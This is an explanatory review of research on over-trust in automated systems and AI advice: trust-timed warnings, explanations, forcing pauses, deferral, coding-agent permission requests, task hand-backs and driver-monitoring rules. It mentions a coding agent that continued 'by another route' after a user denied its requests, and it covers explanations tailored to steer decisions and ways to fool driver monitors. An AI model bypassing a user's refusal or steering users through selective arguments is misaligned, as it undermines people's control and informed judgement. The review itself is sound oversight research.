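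These two groups seem to have differed before the warnings could have had much effect. At the ninth checkpoint, the first with a reported cue rate, 78% of the triangle group triggered a cue, compared with 48% of the sentence group. If nobody had seen a warning before then, the sentence group was already relying less on the inspector, and part of its later lead over the triangle group was not due to wording. This is hard to settle because the article is inconsistent about when cues began. The groups' manual rates had not differed significantly in clear weather.

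The experimenters also set the inspector's reliability, so every warning came during a storm, when people were better at the task than the machine. A system that had to estimate its own reliability would sometimes warn people who were right to rely on it, and the experiment doesn't show how they would respond after several mistaken warnings.

Because no warnings appeared in clear weather, it is also unclear whether people reconsidered the inspector's reliability or just did as the balloon suggested. Either would raise the manual rate in a storm. But someone who just obeyed would also have obeyed a mistaken warning in clear weather, switching from an inspector that was right 90% of the time to manual inspection, which people got right 81% of the time. They would have shifted their trust from the inspector to the warning without getting better at judging when to rely on either.

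The detector may have contributed little to the warning's effect. It was designed to identify people who repeatedly chose "Auto" during the storm, but a much simpler program could have shown the warning to everyone when the storm began, or to anyone who pressed "Auto" while it lasted. Okamura and Yamada tested neither alternative, and they had no group that received the same warnings at random times. Their results are evidence that a clearly worded warning can change what people do in a storm, but not that detecting over-trust made the warning more effective.

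Carter and colleagues' random voice was this kind of control, and let them separate the effect of the information from the effect of a livelier voice. Fukuchi and Yamada compared their selective cues with randomly timed ones, but did not randomly assign people to the two conditions. A fair test for the drone would randomly assign people to get warnings either when the program detected over-trust or at random points in both kinds of weather, with the same number of warnings in each group. If people with randomly timed warnings did as many storm inspections by hand as the other group, but also stopped using the inspector in clear weather, the detector would be useful because it prevented unnecessary warnings.

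## Explanations, counter-arguments and pauses timed to the user's trust

A warning can make users doubt a system without helping them judge whether a particular answer is right. A system could instead give reasons for or against its answer, or make the user wait before deciding. Srinivasan and Thomason tested all three, timing them to moments when users reported very low or very high trust. They also showed some groups the explanations regardless of trust, a comparison missing from the drone experiment.

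As in the sessions used to test the trust estimators, people answered each of 30 questions alone, then again with the AI's advice and confidence. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI out of 10. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, in groups of 30. Doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients, in groups of 20.

The AI was simulated by a program that picked a confidence between 50% and 95% for each problem, then decided at random, with that probability, whether the advice would be right. A second version of the science task used an overconfident AI, which was right 64% of the time instead of 71%. Without help, laypeople were right 67% of the time and doctors 74%. Because the people and the AI had similar accuracy, following the AI more or less often would help little by itself, so people had to get better at telling its right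 answers from its wrong ones.

Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases where the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's, so they leave out mistakes that doctor and AI both made.

### Arguments for and against the AI's answer

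When a user's trust was below 5, the program added an explanation supporting the AI's advice. The language model GPT-4o had written a three- or four-sentence explanation for every option, right or wrong. The user could not give a final answer until 15 seconds after the advice appeared.

When trust was above 8, the program showed a counter-explanation, in which the AI kept its answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. In one case, the AI diagnosed a hoarse seven-year-old boy with acute laryngitis. The counter-explanation was that his pain was in the right tonsil and under the jaw, which might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis.

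The table compares people who received these explanations only when their trust was low or high with people who never received them. It covers disagreements with the AI at those levels of trust, and the ranges span the two science tasks and diagnosis.

| Response | Trust | Fall in the error it targets | Fall in under-reliance plus over-reliance | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | below 5 | 13–31% (under-reliance) | 9–38% | 10–19% |
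| Counter-explanation | above 8 | 10–23% (over-reliance) | 19–36% | 8–20% |

Showing explanations at every disagreement was less effective than timing them to the user's trust. Constant supporting explanations lowered doctors' accuracy. In the science task with the well-calibrated AI, they also made people with low trust reject more right answers than people who saw no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that users saw too many convincing arguments for wrong answers and stopped believing the explanations. This is plausible because users learned the right answer each time, and GPT-4o had argued for every option equally. Constant counter-explanations helped less than well-timed ones, and with the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with them than without them.

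In at least one setting, the counter-explanations also seem to have had an unexpected benefit, helping people accept the AI's answer when it was right. The combined error fell by more than over-reliance did, so under-reliance must have fallen too. One possible reason is that a weak objection can be reassuring. For a question about why water dissolves salts, the AI's answer was water's strong polarity, and GPT-4o's best objection was that a low pH might help some salts dissolve. A reader who sees no stronger objection has some reason to accept the answer.

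Supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust each worked about as well when combined in one session as they had alone. Users therefore seem able to cope with an AI that sometimes argues for its answers and sometimes against them, at least over 30 problems.

### Percentages or percentage points

Srinivasan and Thomason don't say whether these reductions are relative or in percentage points. If under-reliance started at 60%, a "30% reduction" would leave it at 42% if relative, or at 30% if in percentage points.

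The science task offers a way to check. With only two options, either the user or the AI is right whenever they disagree. Given their overall accuracy, each would be right in about half of the disagreements, so:

Final accuracy ≈ 1 − (under-reliance + over-reliance) / 2

A fall of 38 percentage points in the combined error should therefore raise accuracy by about 19 points, and those are the two largest figures reported for supporting explanations. For counter-explanations, a fall of 36 points should raise accuracy by 18, close to the reported 20. Relative reductions would fit this pattern only if the two error rates added up to about 67% at the start. The reported reductions are therefore probably in percentage points, although this is an inference.

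The "38%" in the paper's summary is also easy to misread. It is the drop in the sum of two error rates, a sum that can reach 200%, so the average of the two rates fell by 19 points.

If the figures are percentage points, supporting explanations also increased over-reliance in at least one setting. Under-reliance there fell by at least 13 points but the combined error fell by only nine, so over-reliance must have risen by at least four. One would expect this from a persuasive argument that appears whether the AI is right or wrong.

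### A test with a real language model

The researchers repeated the science task with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, in place of the simulated AI. The model answered each question ten times. The researchers used its most common answer as the advice and the share of attempts that gave that answer as its confidence. When users' trust was low, they saw the reasoning from an attempt that supported the advice, and when it was high, they saw the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer.

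There were 30 people in each of two groups, and here the paper gives the rates themselves:

| Measure | No intervention | Timed explanations | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% | −20.7 | −32% |
| Over-reliance, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% | −14.0 | −25% |
| Accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% | +9.4 | +16% |

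This is better evidence about chatbots than the results from the simulated AI, because the same model produced the advice, the confidence and the arguments. But the experiment had no group that always saw explanations, so it can't show that the timing mattered.

The method also cannot help when all ten attempts reach the same wrong answer. There is then no opposing argument to show, so a user with high trust gets no counter-explanation for the error they are most likely to accept.

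### What the timing responds to

The program intervenes when trust is extreme, without checking whether it differs from the AI's reliability. Srinivasan and Thomason chose the thresholds of 5 and 8 because people in the baseline sessions made the most reliance errors when their trust fell outside that range. People rated how far they trusted the AI to help them with the task, so a rating of 9 doesn't mean they thought the AI was right 90% of the time.

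The program also ignored the AI's confidence, even though it had that information. In the calibrated settings, this confidence was an accurate estimate of the AI's chance of being right on each problem. A user with a trust of 9 would get a counter-explanation even for an answer that was 95% likely to be correct, and a user with a trust of 6 would get none for an answer that was only 50% likely to be correct. The researchers suggest that a rule combining trust with the confidence of both user and AI might do better.

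Users rated their own trust, and the researchers' attempts to infer it from the interaction history were not very accurate. Asking for the ratings doesn't seem to have distorted the results. In a separate check, people who rated their trust were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people who didn't, and the two groups had similar rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

The effect of showing users the right answer after every problem is harder to dismiss. This feedback let them adjust their trust to the AI's record, which may be why their trust ratings predicted their behaviour so well. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) gave 300 people 15 decisions without telling them whether they had been right. Their answers to a trust questionnaire at the end correlated only weakly with how often they had followed the AI. The two experiments measured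 trust differently, so feedback may not be the only reason for the different results. Still, a cue triggered by reported trust may work less well where users rarely learn the right answer.

### Whether the groups were alike

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but a comparison of low-trust moments uses only part of each group's data. Each intervention can change a user's later trust, and so can affect which moments the comparison includes.

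Suppose ten people in each group begin with a trust of 9. In one group, counter-explanations lower the trust of the five most cautious people to 7. That group's later high-trust moments then come only from the five least cautious people, while the other group's still come from all ten. The counter-explanations would therefore look less effective than they were. If they instead lowered the trust of the least cautious people, they would look more effective.

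The comparison across all disagreements is more reliable because it doesn't select moments by trust, which avoids most of this problem. In that comparison, well-timed supporting explanations still reduced errors and raised accuracy in every setting, and well-timed counter-explanations did so in almost every setting, though by less than at high trust.

In a better experiment, the system would show the explanation at random half the time when a user's trust crossed a threshold. Researchers could then compare similar moments with and without an explanation. People in the "always" groups saw more explanations, and at different times, so their poorer results may come from the quantity. Adding a group that received as many explanations as the trust-timed group, but at random moments, would help separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

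The results also come from a small number of people. The main analysis counts interactions, so someone whose trust stays low for most of the session strongly influences the low-trust figures. The researchers also averaged the results by person, leaving out anyone with fewer than three relevant disagreements. For low or high trust, that left fewer than ten people in most groups, and fewer than five for the combined error.

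### Pauses and cognitive forcing

The last type of intervention gave users no new information and only made them wait. When trust was high, the program showed the AI's advice, asked the user to consider it carefully and blocked the final answer for ten seconds. This reduced the combined error and improved accuracy. When trust was low, the program displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before revealing the advice. This made little difference.

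The researchers tested both delays only on science questions with the well-calibrated AI, and they didn't test an always-on version of either, so pausing everyone might have worked as well as pausing people with high trust. Supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, which may account for part of their effect.

Pauses are a type of cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick, intuitive decisions to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these designs to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

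Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements. The experiment included three forcing designs:

- People gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.
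- People saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- People waited 30 seconds, while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with those designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs, a relative drop of 25%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

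Overall performance did not improve, however. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that when it was right, people did slightly worse with forcing, at roughly 67% correct instead of 72%. That difference is estimated from rounded averages and could be due to chance, but it would explain why people did no better overall even though they followed the AI's wrong advice less often.

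The benefits also went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11%. For everyone else the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The people who gained the most also liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones. Buçinca and colleagues therefore recommended using forcing only in the small share of cases where it would probably improve the decision, which is close to the aim of the trust-triggered pause.

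Later tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, people judged whether university students were likely to drop out, with help from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Having to decide before seeing the AI's prediction increased over-reliance. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

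*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes experiments in which deciding first helped. People judged the guilt of defendants with help from a supposed AI that made mistakes. Its wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before making their own judgment. This task and the one about students both asked for a yes-or-no judgment about a person, so the type of task doesn't obviously explain why deciding first helped in one and hurt in the other.

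Everyone in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments answered before seeing the advice, so the pause was a second forcing step. This may also explain why the "thinking" message had so little effect. People in the meal experiment could use the wait to form an opinion, but those in the science task had already formed one and had no advice to compare it with yet. A pause after the advice at least let them weigh the two answers. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the two delays differed in the user's level of trust as well as in whether they came before or after the advice.

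Extra time does not guarantee better thinking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deliberated for longer when the stakes were higher, yet tended to follow wrong advice more often. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) sets up a comparison between two versions of a writing tool to separate the effect of time from that of thought. One version unlocks AI help when the user has engaged with the task, while the other unlocks it after a comparable delay, whatever the user has done. The same comparison would show whether a pause works because users think about the advice or only because they can't accept it at once.

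### Selective disclosure and manipulation

A system that times its explanations to the user's trust also controls which arguments the user sees. Two doctors could examine the same patient and receive the same AI diagnosis, but one who rated their trust at 4 would see the case for the diagnosis, while one who rated it at 9 would see the case against it. Neither doctor would know that the system had the other argument.

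The same technique can be used for purposes other than calibrating trust. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, modelled how people respond to an AI's recommendations and explanations, then altered the explanations to push them towards particular decisions. This worked whether the aim was to help or to mislead, and people often noticed nothing wrong. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that explanations tailored to the criteria a person uses can also steer their choices, especially when inaccurate but plausible. A company that wanted more people to use its assistant could keep the supporting explanations and leave out the counter-explanations.

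Parts of the trust experiments were misleading. The message "The AI is thinking..." described reasoning that was not happening, because the researchers had fixed the simulated AI's advice beforehand. The 30-second message in the meal experiment was misleading in the same way. GPT-4o was instructed to make a convincing case for each diagnosis "even if you don't believe" it was correct. For counter-explanations, it was told to write as though it believed the diagnosis, whether or not it did.

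Srinivasan and Thomason reply that the interventions are meant to recognise when trust is interfering with a user's reasoning, not to manipulate anyone. They reject misrepresenting what the AI believes and encourage developers to disclose that an assistant is modelling the user's trust. They accept that selective disclosure won't suit every context, but defend it on the grounds that full explanations often lead people to over-rely on AI. Their results give this some support, since people who always saw explanations generally did worse than people who saw them selectively.

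Disclosing that the assistant estimates users' trust answers only part of the objection. A doctor who has been told this still doesn't know that the program is leaving out an argument against the diagnosis. A button that reveals the other argument would fix that without showing both to everyone. Disclosure might also weaken the effect, if users discount a supporting argument once they know it appeared because their trust was low. The experiments did not test such a button or whether disclosure weakens the effect.

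A ban on misrepresenting the AI's beliefs would rule out the "thinking" message and the arguments written on instruction, but not every timed intervention. Llama's explanations came from its own attempts at the question, including attempts that had reached the other answer. The pause at high trust involved no pretence, since the program only asked people to consider the advice and gave them ten seconds to do it.

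## Handing the task back to the user

Warnings, explanations and pauses leave the system's answer in place and ask the user to think again. In a hand-back, the system deliberately gives the user a task or decision that it would otherwise have handled itself. Designers do this for three different reasons:

| Purpose | Usual trigger | What the user receives | When the system resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
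| Avoid a likely failure | Low confidence, or conditions the system can't handle | A case to decide or a vehicle to control | At the next case, or when conditions improve |
| Get a decision before acting | An unclear request or a risky action | A question or a request for approval | As soon as the user answers |
| Keep the user attentive and practised | A schedule, or signs that the user is missing failures | The whole task, for several minutes | After a set time |

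### Declining a task

An AI decision aid can withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong and leave the case to a person, which researchers call abstention, deferral or selective prediction. They often estimate the benefit by simulation, combining the AI's answers on the cases it keeps with people's unaided answers on the rest. This assumes that knowing the AI has abstained doesn't change people's decisions.

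*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians. They treated hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

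For conditions where the AI's prediction was a candidate for withholding, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the AI's predictions. Deferral recovered part of this loss, but it also led clinicians to miss a needed treatment significantly more often than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that for these patients, too little treatment may do more harm than too much.

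Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had ticked a box beforehand to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

The conditions were also more favourable than a real system would have, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Only 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. If a system that is right 90% of the time used the error detector from the earlier worked example, more than half of the answers it withheld would be correct, so clinicians would lose much more good advice.

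A designer must also choose what to show when the AI defers. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes an experiment with wildlife-camera photos in which people saw the AI's prediction, a notice that it had deferred, both, or neither. Showing the prediction gives people more information but exposes them to an answer the system rated unreliable.

### Agents that stop to ask

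An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. When it stops to ask something, the user usually makes one decision and the agent continues.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. When Claude Code stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, clarifying a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and seeking approval for an action in 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

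Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. But these are averages, and the users who let the agent run without manual approval may not be the ones who interrupt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

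### Approval without reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same article reports a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

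An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Developers protecting their own code might do better, but to match the classifier they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

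Users may also be unable to judge a request they have read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

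Developers have tried several ways to ask less often:

- They can confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can act without approval. Anthropic found that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports.
- They can ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes what the agent intends to do, though users may also reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another approach.
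- They can have a classifier check the actions and involve the user only when necessary. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in this mode lead to any interruption.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking for manual approval. In Anthropic's own test, human reviewers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did, though someone who has seen few requests that day may read them more carefully. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects to automatic reviewers because users may have little or no control over them.

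A "deny" button doesn't let users specify whether they object to one command or to the goal behind it. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the person could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had set.

### Returning a task the system could do

People who only watch a machine tend to miss its failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether doing the machine's task by hand for a while would help. In a flight simulator, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They also had to catch any engine malfunctions it missed.

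The experiment lasted for three 30-minute sessions and compared three arrangements:

- Everyone in one group took over engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, on the assumption that their attention would have slipped by then.
- In another group, people took over at the same point only if they had been missing too many malfunctions.
- In the control group, the automation kept the task throughout.

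*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) reports early results from 18 people who were not pilots. During the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35% of the malfunctions that the automation missed. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two groups that could receive the task caught about 62%. People in an earlier experiment caught over 75% when they monitored the engines by hand throughout.

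In the first ten minutes after the automation resumed, those two groups caught 60% of malfunctions and the control group caught roughly 30%, but the gap then narrowed. In a follow-up experiment, people took over twice, 30 minutes apart, and their detection rate stayed above its original level. Experienced pilots also improved after taking over once, though they started from a higher level.

The two versions of the return worked about equally well, but this is weak evidence that measuring each person's attention is unnecessary. People in the measured group got the task back if their detection rate was below 57%, and the average was only 35%, so nearly all of them probably received it anyway. With about six people in each group, the experiment could hardly have shown whether choosing the right people mattered.

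Later attempts to reproduce the benefit have been disappointing. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave half of 54 students repeated five-minute periods of manual monitoring. These students caught more malfunctions during those periods but not afterwards. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, found no significant effect in an experiment with 60 people, though only one of their five groups was not handed the task back.

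Five minutes may be too short, and a small control group could hide a real effect. Unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation, though, because Mouloua, who worked on the original experiment, also supervised Jones and co-authored Stader's paper. A return to manual work clearly makes people attentive while they are doing it, but the evidence that they stay attentive afterwards is weak.

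Handing the task back often may also hurt performance. In another experiment in Morrison's report, performance was worse when control of a steering task switched back and forth more often. The drop seemed smaller when people chose when to switch.

### How long people need to regain control

Handing a task back can give people control when they are least prepared to use it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of automation*, points out that an operator who takes over an industrial process needs manual skill to stabilise it and an understanding of it to diagnose the fault. Someone who has spent hours watching the system has practised neither, and the system is most likely to hand over when something unusual is happening.

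How much work the automation has been doing also seems to matter. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) used a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation sometimes failed to keep aircraft apart. People resolved these missed conflicts faster when the automation had been giving them less help.

Much of the evidence on timing comes from conditionally automated cars, in which drivers can do something else until the car asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines takeover time as the interval between that request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the research they reviewed, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.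 At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

Some drivers also take much longer than average to take back control, so a car that allows only the average time will leave many of them without enough. Drivers tend to take longer when another activity has occupied their minds. They respond faster in an emergency, but not necessarily better. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time tend to overreact, while those with more time handle the car more steadily and have fewer accidents.

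A driver who has started to steer or brake may not yet have regained full control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a further period in which the driver has to deal with the problem that prompted the takeover and settle back into driving. In one study it cites, some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to prevent a collision.

Requests can also come too early. A driver who sees no reason for a request may treat it as a false alarm, and Liang and colleagues conclude that very long notice makes takeovers worse. They propose setting the notice for each situation:

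Notice given = predicted takeover time + safety margin

If a car predicts that a driver absorbed in a film will need six seconds to take over, and the designer wants a three-second margin, the car would alert the driver nine seconds before they must be in control. Predicting takeover time is the hard part. Liang and colleagues identify 23 factors that affect it.

Real cars can give far less notice than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two cars that asked the driver to take over when they were about to drift out of their lane. One gave an average of 0.56 seconds' notice and the other 0.47, about a fifth of the average takeover time. A driver who waited for the request would almost certainly have taken over too late.

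A system can plan to hand back control early only if it can predict when it will reach its limits. A car may be able to predict that it will reach a motorway exit in two minutes, but it can't give advance notice of a sensor failure. When drivers could not regain control in time, some researchers recommend that the car stop itself without issuing a takeover request.

Other users have more time. Pilots sometimes have several minutes to diagnose a problem and take control, according to a researcher quoted in Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk*. A coding agent can usually wait until its user is ready, but the user may need to work out what the agent has done over the past hour before judging its next step. A request that shows only a command doesn't help them do that.

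### Which hand-backs respond to over-trust

Most systems hand a task back because of their own situation, regardless of how much the user trusts them. A decision aid abstains when it is uncertain, an agent asks when a request is unclear or an action looks risky, and a car requests a takeover when it reaches its limits. A user who checks everything would get the same hand-back as one who checks nothing. Parasuraman and colleagues also ignored individual differences in their experiment when they returned the task on a schedule, assuming that everyone's attention had slipped.

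The version with the 57% trigger did respond to the user, and so do cars whose automation disengages when it detects an inattentive driver. Neither measures trust directly. People may miss engine malfunctions because they trust the automation too much, or because steering and managing fuel keep them too busy.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people's rates of over-reliance stayed stable throughout an experiment, although personality tests could not reliably predict them. If a system later learns which of its answers were wrong, it could therefore measure how often each person accepts wrong answers early on and return more tasks to those who accept too many.

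People who rely too much on a system may also be the least ready to take over from it. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* proposes that a system should give up control when it judges itself less reliable than the human. By that rule, a car that is driving well should not hand control to a driver who is looking at a phone, even though doing so is a sign of over-trust. A safer approach would be to get the driver's attention first, or to return the task later, with notice, on a quiet stretch of road.

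## How partially automated cars detect inattention and escalate their alerts

A partially automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and stay ready to act. Because the driver supervises all the time, rather than choosing between "auto" and "manual" for each picture as people did in the drone simulator, over-trust shows up as supervising too little. The car therefore monitors the driver's hands and face for signs of inattention. If it finds any, it gives increasingly forceful alerts and brings itself to a stop if the driver still doesn't respond.

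The main international rules are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). They apply in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. According to the regulation's introduction, monitoring is necessary because the better a system works, the more likely drivers are to assume it always will, and to supervise it less.

### What the car senses

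Each sensor picks up one physical sign of attention and misses others:

| Sensor | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Small turning forces from the driver's hands | A light grip on a straight road, or a weight hung on the wheel in place of a hand |
| Touch on the wheel | Contact with the rim | A driver who holds the wheel with one hand and a phone in the other |
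| Camera: head position | A head turned away from the road | Eyes that move while the head stays still |
| Camera: gaze | Where the eyes point | A driver who looks ahead but is thinking about something else |
| Camera: eyelids | Closed eyes | A drowsy driver whose eyes are still open |

Under older UN rules, cars had to check only that the driver was holding the wheel. Mütze (2024), of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), points out in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that a weight on the wheel can fool some of these cars. Regulation No. 171 also requires cars to track the driver's gaze, but they may use head position when the camera can't make out the eyes or when head position reveals inattention sooner.

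Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, tests whether driver monitoring systems detect two kinds of movement. In its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), drivers turn the whole head in an "owl" movement and shift their eyes while barely moving the head in a "lizard" movement. A camera that tracked only the head would miss most lizard movements. Test drivers also wear a randomly chosen accessory meant to obstruct the camera's view.

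A driver can easily reset a simple timer for long glances away from the road. Under Regulation No. 171, a driver counts as attentive again after looking back at the road for a suitable time, which must be at least 0.2 seconds. If a car applied only that minimum, a driver could repeatedly read a phone for 4.8 seconds and look up for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking away without ever getting an alert. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated glances but lets them choose the method. Euro NCAP also tests for repeated glances, using cars that add up the time spent looking away and reset the total only after a long enough look at the road.

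Euro NCAP expects the car to recognise a microsleep when the driver's eyes have been closed for one to two seconds, and sleep after three seconds. Test drivers can't easily become drowsy on cue, so Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's account of how the car detects drowsiness.

No sensor in the table can detect whether a driver who is looking ahead is thinking about the road. The introduction to Regulation No. 171 acknowledges that current systems can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement". The problem is worse in hands-free driving, because the car has no evidence from the driver's hands and must rely mostly on the eyes.

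### From the first alert to a stopped car

Suppose a driver on a motorway at 120 km/h begins reading a message on a phone in their lap. Under the original 2024 text of Regulation No. 171, the car must respond no later than this:

| Time since looking away | Distance travelled | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 170 m | A visual request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration |
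| 8 seconds | 270 m | A more intense request, always with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | 430 m | An instruction to take over the steering, or both steering and speed |
| 18 seconds | 600 m | The start of an automatic stop |

The driver can end the first two alerts by looking back at the road. The third, a "direct control alert", ends only when the driver takes over as instructed. If the driver does nothing, the car must stop safely. On a motorway, cars that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower lane or an emergency lane while stopping, if it is safe.

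These are the latest permitted times, and manufacturers may warn sooner, skip stages or combine them. Some cars also pulse the brakes, which a driver can feel without looking at a screen.

The sequence is slower when the driver's hands are off the wheel but their eyes are on the road. A visual reminder must appear within 10 seconds, a sound or vibration within 20, and the automatic stop must begin within 30. If the car can't confirm that the driver is looking at the road, each step comes five seconds earlier.

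Even the slower sequence is a large improvement on the older rules. According to Mütze, the older rules allowed 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 before an audible one, and the system switched itself off after a minute without hands on the wheel. At 120 km/h, the car would travel two kilometres in that minute, and switching off would leave a sleeping driver in sole control.

The final step is a lockout, which prevents the driver from using the automation again until they next start the car. Regulation No. 171 requires a lockout no later than the second automatic stop triggered by the driver's inattention. A lockout leaves all the driving to someone who has been ignoring alerts, so it is much safer once the car has stopped.

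### UN rules, Euro NCAP and IIHS

In the United States, the best-known criteria come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes how it rates these systems. Its criteria differ from the European ones in several ways:

| | Regulation No. 171 (2024 text) | Euro NCAP (2026 tests) | IIHS (2024 ratings) |
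|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Condition for approval | Voluntary rating | Voluntary rating |
| First alert for looking away | 5 seconds | 3–4 seconds | 10 seconds, with two kinds of signal |
| Escalation | 8 seconds | Separate warning before an emergency stop | Third kind of signal, or slowing down, before 20 seconds |
| Slowing or stopping | Begins by 18 seconds | Extra credit; test drivers stay unresponsive for at least 13–14 seconds | Begins by 35 seconds |
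| Lockout | By the second automatic stop | Not part of these tests | After one failure to respond |
| Emergency call | Not in the alert sequence | Not part of these tests | Required |

IIHS allows twice as long as the UN rules before the first alert, but it is stricter about what happens when the driver never responds. Euro NCAP's times are the shortest, but they come from tests that normally run with adaptive cruise control and lane centring switched off. These tests therefore measure how well a car monitors someone driving it rather than someone supervising its automation. Euro NCAP grades assisted driving separately, under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026).

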